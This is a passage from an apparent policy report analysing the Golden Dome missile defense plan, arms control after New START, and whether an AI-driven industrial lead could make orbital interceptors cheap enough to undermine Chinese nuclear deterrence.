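In a May 2025 joint statement, Russia and China called the plan for Golden Dome deeply destabilizing and objected that it denied the link between offensive and defensive weapons. Russia has long responded to American missile defense by developing weapons designed to evade it, including the Avangard glide vehicle.

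In 2016, before Golden Dome, Glaser and Fetter reported that Chinese officials saw American missile defense as a long-term threat to their ability to retaliate and a source of American leverage in a crisis. The officials wanted to know whether Washington accepted that China would always be able to retaliate, but American policy left this unclear. Chinese experts asked how the United States could fail to answer so simple a question. However, one analyst found that China's own research on defeating missile defenses was making its experts less anxious about them.

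China's arsenal has grown quickly since then. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) estimated that China had about 350 deliverable warheads and was on course for 700 within a few years, and it cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. The latest estimate of China's whole stockpile is 620 warheads.

Golden Dome cannot have started this buildup, which began after 2011. Earlier American defenses may have contributed, as Zhang's account of Chinese thinking suggests, but they seem too small to explain all of it. If the United States fired four of its 44 interceptors at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads. China could have overcome that with a few dozen extra missiles or good decoys, but it built more than 300 silos. Fear of American counterforce weapons better explains that many silos, because they give an attacker more targets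 to destroy. China may also want parity with the United States and Russia, or the option of threatening a limited nuclear attack during a war over Taiwan. But silos last for decades, and Chinese planners may have been preparing for a much larger shield than the existing one.

### Arms control after New START

No treaty now limits American or Russian long-range nuclear forces or missile defenses. New START expired on February 5, 2026. Two days later, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

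President Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year if the United States did the same. American officials were not interested and said they wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), published when the six months ran out. In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the UN in Geneva, complained that Washington had confirmed it was ready to load reserve warheads and convert some bombers back to nuclear use, Russian state media reported (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026).

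In late September, Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said US-Russia arms control talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian arsenals.

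A growing shield would make an agreement harder to reach. Every missile a rival gives up makes the other side's interceptors more effective, so Russia and China have little reason to accept a cap on missiles without one on interceptors. Limiting interceptors in orbit would also be difficult because, although anyone can count satellites, it is hard to tell which ones are weapons. Photographs of China's Shiyan-33 satellite taken from about 50 km away did not establish what it was.

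### The danger while the shield is going up

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent in five years has reason to act before then. Building more missiles is the slowest response and probably the safest.

A faster option is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads land. In the example with 600 warheads, this raises the number that get through the shield from 43 to 138. But it would leave Chinese leaders 30 minutes or less to detect an attack, decide and fire, or about 15 minutes if the American missiles came from submarines. A false alarm could start a nuclear war. China could instead authorize officers in the field to launch if its leaders were dead or cut off. That would protect its ability to retaliate but give more people the power to start a war by mistake.

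The most dangerous response is to strike first. A shield that can stop at most 90 warheads gives the rival a strong reason not to wait. If the rival fires all 600 of its warheads at once, 510 arrive, but if it first absorbs the strike described earlier, it has 120 left to fire and only 30 arrive. Without a shield, all 600 or all 120 would arrive, so the shield raises the advantage of firing first from 5:1 to 17:1.

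Even so, firing first would mean near-certain destruction, so it would make sense only to a government convinced that an attack is coming. Glaser and Fetter add that China can't destroy much of the American nuclear force, which weakens the usual reason to strike first. They worry more that China, fearing it would lose its nuclear weapons later, might fire a few early in a conventional war to frighten the United States into stopping.

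The United States would be under pressure too. Once Chinese trucks leave their bases and disperse, a disarming strike becomes much less effective, so American commanders would have reason to attack as soon as they saw the trucks moving. Chinese leaders know this and might disperse the trucks earlier, which could look like preparation for an attack. Some strategists think this danger is useful because it makes China more cautious about starting a conventional war. Glaser and Fetter think the fog of war already makes China cautious enough, and that the extra pressure would make nuclear war more likely overall.

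### The case for a limited shield

Supporters of missile defense reply that the United States is already vulnerable and that its rivals are building up anyway. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, Peters (2026) argues that mutual vulnerability no longer applies when there are three major nuclear powers, because any two acting together could gain first-strike superiority over the third. He wants the United States to abandon it as a policy. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) argues instead that deterrence requires only a force that can survive and retaliate, and that anything more signals offensive intent. American submarines are a strong reason to doubt Peters' premise, since Glaser and Fetter estimate that the warheads on just one could kill more than 80 million people in China.

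The case for defense is stronger against small attacks. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress recommended homeland defenses that could "deter and defeat coercive attacks by Russia and China", as the Atlantic Council notes. A coercive attack might be one or two missiles fired to frighten the United States out of a war. Lieber and Press (2016) expect the United States to fight conventional wars against nuclear-armed countries more often, and a country losing such a war may see few other ways to stop it.

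A shield that could reliably stop ten missiles would force an attacker to fire more than ten at once, which the United States might take for the start of an all-out attack. Many governments that would consider firing one missile would probably not fire a dozen. The attacker could send its warhead by cruise missile instead, but it would need a ship or aircraft within range.

Limited defense could also help against North Korea. Brookings' *Defending America* (2001) describes the worry that a small state able to hit American cities could deter the United States from defending its allies. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) says North Korea's arsenal has since grown enough to raise doubts about whether the existing American system is adequate. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, wrote that a defense aimed only at such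 states would be a "normal" security issue, to be decided by weighing its costs and benefits.

A shield might save a city from an accidental launch, but this protection is harder to value because nobody knows how likely such a launch is. Issues in Science and Technology's *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective* raises the possibility that a defense against asteroids should come first, since scientists can at least estimate the odds of an impact.

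Supporters also argue that even a leaky shield would make a disarming strike on the United States harder to plan, because the attacker cannot know which of its warheads will get through. This uncertainty helps less against retaliation, because a rival then needs to hit only some of many cities and does not much care which.

These benefits are harder to accept because an orbital shield meant for small attackers would also threaten larger ones. Satellites that pass over North Korea also pass over China. By this report's estimate, a constellation like CBO's, sized to counter ten missiles launched together, could also take two shots at each of about 55 Chinese missiles that had survived a first strike and were scattered over an area of 2,000 by 1,000 km. Chinese planners would have to prepare for that use whatever the United States said the shield was for.

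## Could an AI-driven industrial lead change the result?

Putting half a million interceptors in orbit is physically possible. The obstacles are cost, a shortage of factories and rockets, and the rival's response. A country with much better AI than its rivals might overcome the first two, and some writers on AI think it could end nuclear deterrence that way.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that after an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth once machines can build more machines, "robot factories could churn out thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. Lamb estimates that a defender needs 4,000 interceptors in orbit for each missile, so thousands would be roughly the minimum.

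*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) names an anti-ballistic missile system as a possible "defensive superweapon" for a country with superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation makes the most detailed case in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He thinks AI could make 100,000 orbital interceptors affordable at about $20 billion. But he calls defense against a fully intact arsenal "implausible" and proposes using the interceptors against the missiles that survive a first strike.

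Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, are more skeptical. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, they agreed that AI could speed up decisions and help engineers design lighter interceptors. But they doubted that it would solve the decoy problem, because software has to learn from data on decoys, and rivals can hide that data or falsify it by staging misleading missile tests. They added that even a perfect missile defense would not stop an underwater drone or a smuggled bomb.

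### How big the job is

China's three large fields hold about 320 silos. Two published ratios give a rough range for the size of a shield that could intercept missiles launched from all of them at once. CBO's design needs 780 interceptors in orbit per missile and fires two shots at each missile, while Lamb's needs 4,000 and fires one. This report calculated the figures in the table, assuming that satellites in both models weigh 2.5 tonnes and last five years, and that each rocket carries 100 tonnes.

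| | 780 per missile | 4,000 per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in orbit | 250,000 | 1.3 million |
| Launches to fill the constellation | 6,200 | 32,000 |
| Launches a year for replacements | 1,200 | 6,400 |

These totals are based on all 320 silos being in one field and firing at once. Accounting for the distances between the three real fields lowers them to roughly 130,000 and 480,000 satellites, with 650 and 2,400 replacement launches a year. Lamb's interceptors probably weigh less than 2.5 tonnes, which would further reduce the number of launches. But ending deterrence would take about four shots at each missile, which doubles the figures based on CBO's design and quadruples those based on Lamb's.

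Replacing satellites in even the 130,000-satellite constellation would mean lifting 65,000 tonnes a year. SpaceX's Falcon 9, the world's busiest rocket, flew about 165 times in 2025 and can carry about 17.5 tonnes to low orbit when SpaceX recovers the booster. The required mass is more than 20 times what 165 such flights could carry. Starship, which is supposed to carry 100 tonnes, had reached orbit only twice by mid-November 2026.

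Stein and colleagues cite SpaceX's talk of launching a million satellites to run AI in orbit. If the company carried out even a quarter of that plan, the United States would have about as much capacity to build and launch satellites as a full shield needs.

### How much a head start is worth

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that if AI and robots did all the work, an economy using 2017 production methods could double its physical output about once a year. The estimate is based on US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today's economy takes decades to double its output, largely because it cannot manufacture workers and so has little reason to build factories that nobody could staff. The online essay *The industrial explosion* gives a similar rate for robot factories that copy themselves.

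Binder concludes that a two-year head start would give a country four times its rival's production. That would be decisive in many kinds of war, but it is much smaller than the cost-exchange ratio for orbital interceptors. At CBO's prices, the defender's economy must be 660 times the size of its rival's to match new missiles while spending the same share of output. If two economies start out the same size and each doubles every year once it automates, the leader needs a head start of more than nine years to reach that ratio. At $2.55 million per satellite, the ratio is 77 and the leader needs a little over six years. These are this report's calculations.

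The United States and South Korea already have a lead of that size over North Korea. Winter-Levy says their combined economic output is about 1,000 times North Korea's. By the equal-burden test, they could afford to outbuild its missiles even at CBO's prices. China is a much harder case. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, which would mean only 50 percent more output in Binder's doubling economy.

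Binder also expects a slow start, with total production taking several years to double for the first time because the economy has few robots and the machine tools to build more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. He counts these years from the point when AI can do essentially all human work, which he says current systems are not close to doing.

The robot industry had not taken off by 2025. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* puts that year's output of robotic arms at about 570,000, with production doubling every eight years. Production of humanoid robots was doubling every six months, but from only about 16,000, and most buyers wanted them for research or marketing.

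### How cheap could AI make an interceptor?

AI could cut the cost of military hardware before robots do the factory work. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that aerospace products are expensive mainly because of white-collar work. At two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration for another 21 to 22 percent. He expects AI to do most of this white-collar work by the mid-2030s and to make military hardware about ten times cheaper. Software development already seems to be ahead of that schedule. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code by August 2026.

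Pimpale's figures directly support a smaller saving than tenfold. If AI did all the research, sales and administration for free, the companies would still pay 31 to 51 percent of their present costs, so prices would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may be worth a few thousand, because makers spread the cost of design and testing over very few units. A program that builds satellites by the hundred thousand would spread that cost over far more units, which is a good reason to expect large savings.

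His estimate for an interceptor goes much further. He assumes $100,000 for a one-tonne satellite and $100 per kilogram to launch it. CBO's price is $22 million, about 220 times his hardware cost. He gets the $100,000 figure by taking an old estimate of about $1 million for a Brilliant Pebble, which was supposed to weigh less than 50 kg, and assuming that mass production and AI would cut the price by a factor of ten.

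Pimpale also argues that AI could "invert the cost-exchange ratio". If an interceptor cost $100,000 and a missile still cost $1 million, he writes, it would become rational to build more interceptors. He compares one interceptor with one missile, which leaves out the absentee problem. With 780 interceptors in orbit for each missile, the defender would pay $78 million to counter a $1 million missile, before launch and replacement costs.

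His argument is stronger with more realistic prices. Suppose a missile costs $100 million and a 2.5-tonne satellite costs $350,000, including launch at his price. Over 20 years, countering one more missile in China's largest field would cost about $1 billion, or 10 times the price of the missile. If the missiles were spread over an area the size of the old Soviet launch zone, countering one more would cost about half the price of the missile, and the defender would win the arms race. So very cheap interceptors could work against scattered missiles even if they lost to concentrated ones, and missiles that survive a first strike are likely to be scattered.

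Pimpale is least sure about production. He thinks AI could design a cheap interceptor, but building hundreds of thousands on schedule depends on practical knowledge that workers pick up on factory floors and rarely write down. Testing is another limit, because even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. Proving that a shield could end deterrence would take about 1,300 successful tests in a row. At $350,000 each, the interceptors for those tests would cost under half a billion dollars, but the target missiles would cost far more.

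AI might also help engineers make the kill vehicle lighter. Wright calculates that a version built only for the boost phase could save about 3 of its 30 kg by leaving out the sensors that detect cold objects. That would take about 250 kg off the satellite. But he warns that going below 30 kg would probably make the interceptor worse at hitting its target, because smaller thrusters could not turn it as sharply.

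### Letting software decide when to fire

In Lamb's case, the defense needs 45 seconds to detect and track a solid-fuel missile, and people then take 30 seconds to decide. Software could remove most or all of the decision time and perhaps some of the detection and tracking time. The next table shows the effect on the size of the constellation, where 1 is the size needed with Lamb's timing against a 170-second missile. It uses the simple sizing formula, which ignores the time interceptors need to accelerate.

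| Release time | Missile burns for 170 s | Missile burns for 100 s |
|---|---|---|
| 75 s, with 30 s for people to decide | 1 | 14 |
| 45 s, as soon as there is a rough track | 0.6 | 3 |
| 30 s, as soon as satellites see the missile | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 15 s | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Automatic firing would shrink the constellation by about 40 percent against the slower missile, and by more if the calculation includes acceleration. Against Chinese missiles that burn for 190 seconds, firing 15 seconds after launch instead of 45 would shrink it by about a third. But clouds usually hide a missile for its first 30 seconds, so firing at 15 seconds would require a new kind of sensor as well as better software.

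As the right-hand column shows, if a rival cut its missiles' burn time from 170 to 100 seconds, a defense in which people decide when to fire would need a constellation about fourteen times as large. The shorter burn would also cancel the defender's gain from automation, since even a defense that fired at 15 seconds would need more interceptors against the 100-second missile than Lamb's needs against the 170-second one.

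Automatic firing could also attack a harmless space launch or research rocket in peacetime, a risk that Stein and colleagues raise. Suppose China launches 100 space rockets a year and the software mistakes one in a thousand for an attack. Over 20 years, the United States would fire on two peaceful Chinese rockets, perhaps with astronauts aboard. More cautious software would make fewer of these mistakes but let more real missiles through, and at 45 seconds it has very little data to go on.

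Governments have no settled rules for this. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that even for nuclear launches, countries have not agreed on what keeping a "human in the loop" means or how to enforce it. A promise about nuclear launches might not cover interceptors, because they aren't nuclear weapons.

A country planning a first strike could avoid much of the problem, because it would know when the war was going to start and could switch on automatic firing minutes before. The system could then fire at anything rising from the rival's territory, and a false alarm would waste interceptors rather than start a war. The time saving is therefore easiest to get in a first strike, the case rivals fear most, although rivals could launch cheap rockets to draw fire.

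### The best case and the rival's reply

A fairly generous scenario for an AI lead combines these improvements. Engineers halve the kill vehicle's mass to 15 kg and use the saving to build an interceptor that adds 8 km/s of velocity. The satellite weighs about 2.7 tonnes and, at Pimpale's prices, costs an improbably low $370,000 in orbit. The defense fires 30 seconds after launch and takes four shots at each missile leaving Hami.

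The table gives this report's estimates, which assume acceleration at 10 g and include replacements over 20 years. A new missile costs the rival $100 million except in the last row. The final column shows the head start that would give the two countries an equal burden if their economies started at the same size and doubled every year once automated.

| Rival's reply | Interceptors in orbit per missile | Cost-exchange ratio | Head start needed |
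|---|---|---|---|
| More of its present missiles (190 s burn) | 460 | 7 | 2.8 years |
| Missiles that burn for 100 s | 6,200 | 92 | 6.5 years |
| The same, if the defense fires at 15 s | 3,100 | 45 | 5.5 years |
| More of its present missiles, built with AI at a tenth of the cost | 460 | 68 | 6.1 years |

The first row is the strongest argument that an AI-driven industrial lead could matter. Against a rival that only builds more of its current missiles, a lead of about three years might be enough. That is a long but conceivable lead in AI for a major power.

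The other rows show how easily a rival could undo this. The figures for the 100-second missile are also too favorable to the defense, because they leave out the time an interceptor needs to descend from orbit. That alone might make the missile impossible to intercept, however much the defender spent.

### Who would finish first?

The rival's best reply is a new missile, so much depends on whether it can build one in time. Pimpale estimates that building the shield would take three to five years, and that a country could go from a sufficient AI lead to a disarming capability in two to five. A new fast-burning missile would probably take at least eight years at historical speeds. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues more generally that if AI greatly speeds up technology, a country may be unable to modify its deterrent fast enough. Its example is the first American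 Columbia-class submarine, whose formal construction began in 2020 and should finish in 2031.

A rival has quicker options, however. It could put missiles in empty silos, add stored warheads, build decoy rockets, or prepare to attack the satellites. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many ways of protecting a nuclear force need no advanced technology. In their view, whether deterrence survives depends on whether the rival adapts faster than the leader advances. If the leader is faster, even for a year or two, the rival faces what they call a window of vulnerability.

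The rival would probably see the shield coming. In the best case above, a constellation against Hami and Yumen would take more than 2,000 Starship flights, even after allowing for the overlap between the fields. Pimpale may be too confident when he says that nobody could disguise this. He suggests elsewhere that a country could pass off nuclear weapons in orbit as data centers, and the same trick might work for interceptors if a company had already launched several hundred thousand real data centers. Secrecy would be harder to keep on the ground, where thousands of people would know about the factories.

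A rival may also have nearly the same AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The research group expects this to be very hard, since companies would want to sell their AI abroad and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. An OpenAI paper on international security says the ways technology spreads are among the most important features of AI, because they affect how fast an advantage erodes.

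China might even pull ahead, since its industrial base is stronger. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build the most capable AI and still win the race for industrial dominance. If China did so, the United States would have to worry about a Chinese missile shield.

A rival that expects to lose the race has reason to stop it early. Hendrycks and his coauthors think rivals would sabotage any country's bid for sole control of advanced AI, and they want governments to make that threat explicit. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Pimpale lists methods of sabotage, from corrupting training data to bombing data centers, and adds that sabotage works only before the lead becomes too large. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that as it gets easier to destroy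 nuclear weapons preventively, every nuclear power has to assume that its own weapons are at greater risk.

Forethought's analysis of economic growth deliberately leaves out military intervention, but anyone planning a shield has to consider it. The constellation would protect nobody until it was nearly complete, so its owner would remain as vulnerable as before for three to five years. The risk of being attacked during those years seems to give the leader a fairly good incentive to sign a treaty, though Pimpale thinks it would have none because the treaty would help only the other side.

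*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that faster military AI would leave governments less time to make decisions in a crisis, and that they might hand nuclear launch decisions to AI. A country facing an automated missile shield and the threat of a fast first strike would be under particular pressure to do so.

### Other ways to disarm a rival

A country that leads in AI might get more from ground-based interceptors than from orbital ones. Ground-based interceptors attack warheads in midcourse, so nearly all of them can be in useful positions. They also do not fall out of orbit every five years, as orbital ones do. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of a ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, though its silo would still cost about $21 million because construction depends on manual labor. If each interceptor carried ten small kill vehicles,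 firing four of them at a warhead would cost about $10 million by this report's estimate, a tenth of the price of a missile with one warhead.

Decoys could undo that advantage. If the missile also released ten balloons and the defense could not tell them from the warhead, it would have to shoot at all 11 objects, raising the cost to about $106 million. Pimpale proposes hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would nudge a light balloon off course but hardly move a warhead. Nobody has deployed such a system. If it worked, it would change the cost-exchange ratio more than any plausible fall in the price of orbital interceptors.

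The alternative to shooting down missiles is to find them before launch. Pimpale proposes radar satellites that detect the faint wake a submarine leaves on the surface, lasers that can detect submarines up to 200 meters down, and underwater drones to follow any that are found. Winter-Levy replies that seawater blocks most signals, that the drones have short ranges, and that submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. A navy can also play recordings of its submarines to confuse listeners. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to stay reliable for at least 20 years.

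Missile trucks look more exposed. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at sorting through such data. A rival can respond with decoys or by putting netting over roads. Winter-Levy points out that an improvement in analyzing existing data might be invisible to other countries, unlike a constellation of satellites. If so, a rival wouldn't know that it needed to hide its trucks better.

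A third approach is to cut off a rival's leaders from their weapons. AI is already good at finding flaws in software, and a cyberattack might delay retaliation long enough for the attacker's other weapons to arrive. But the American command system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell them what to do if the country has been destroyed. The attacker could never fully test its malware, because trying it on the real network might look like the start of a war.

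These methods and a shield help each other. If a first strike missed only one Chinese submarine, the shield would face 12 missiles instead of hundreds. Pimpale says a submarine fires about one missile a minute. By this report's estimate, about four fresh interceptors from CBO's constellation of 7,800 would come within reach every minute, so the constellation could take at least four shots at each missile, even if people took 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors would be more than the shield needed.

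That calculation requires the attacker to be right about how many submarines it missed. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have located all of China's nuclear weapons. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom she and Winter-Levy cite, thinks that some of these search problems may be too hard for even extremely advanced AI, and that countries could also use AI to get better at deception.
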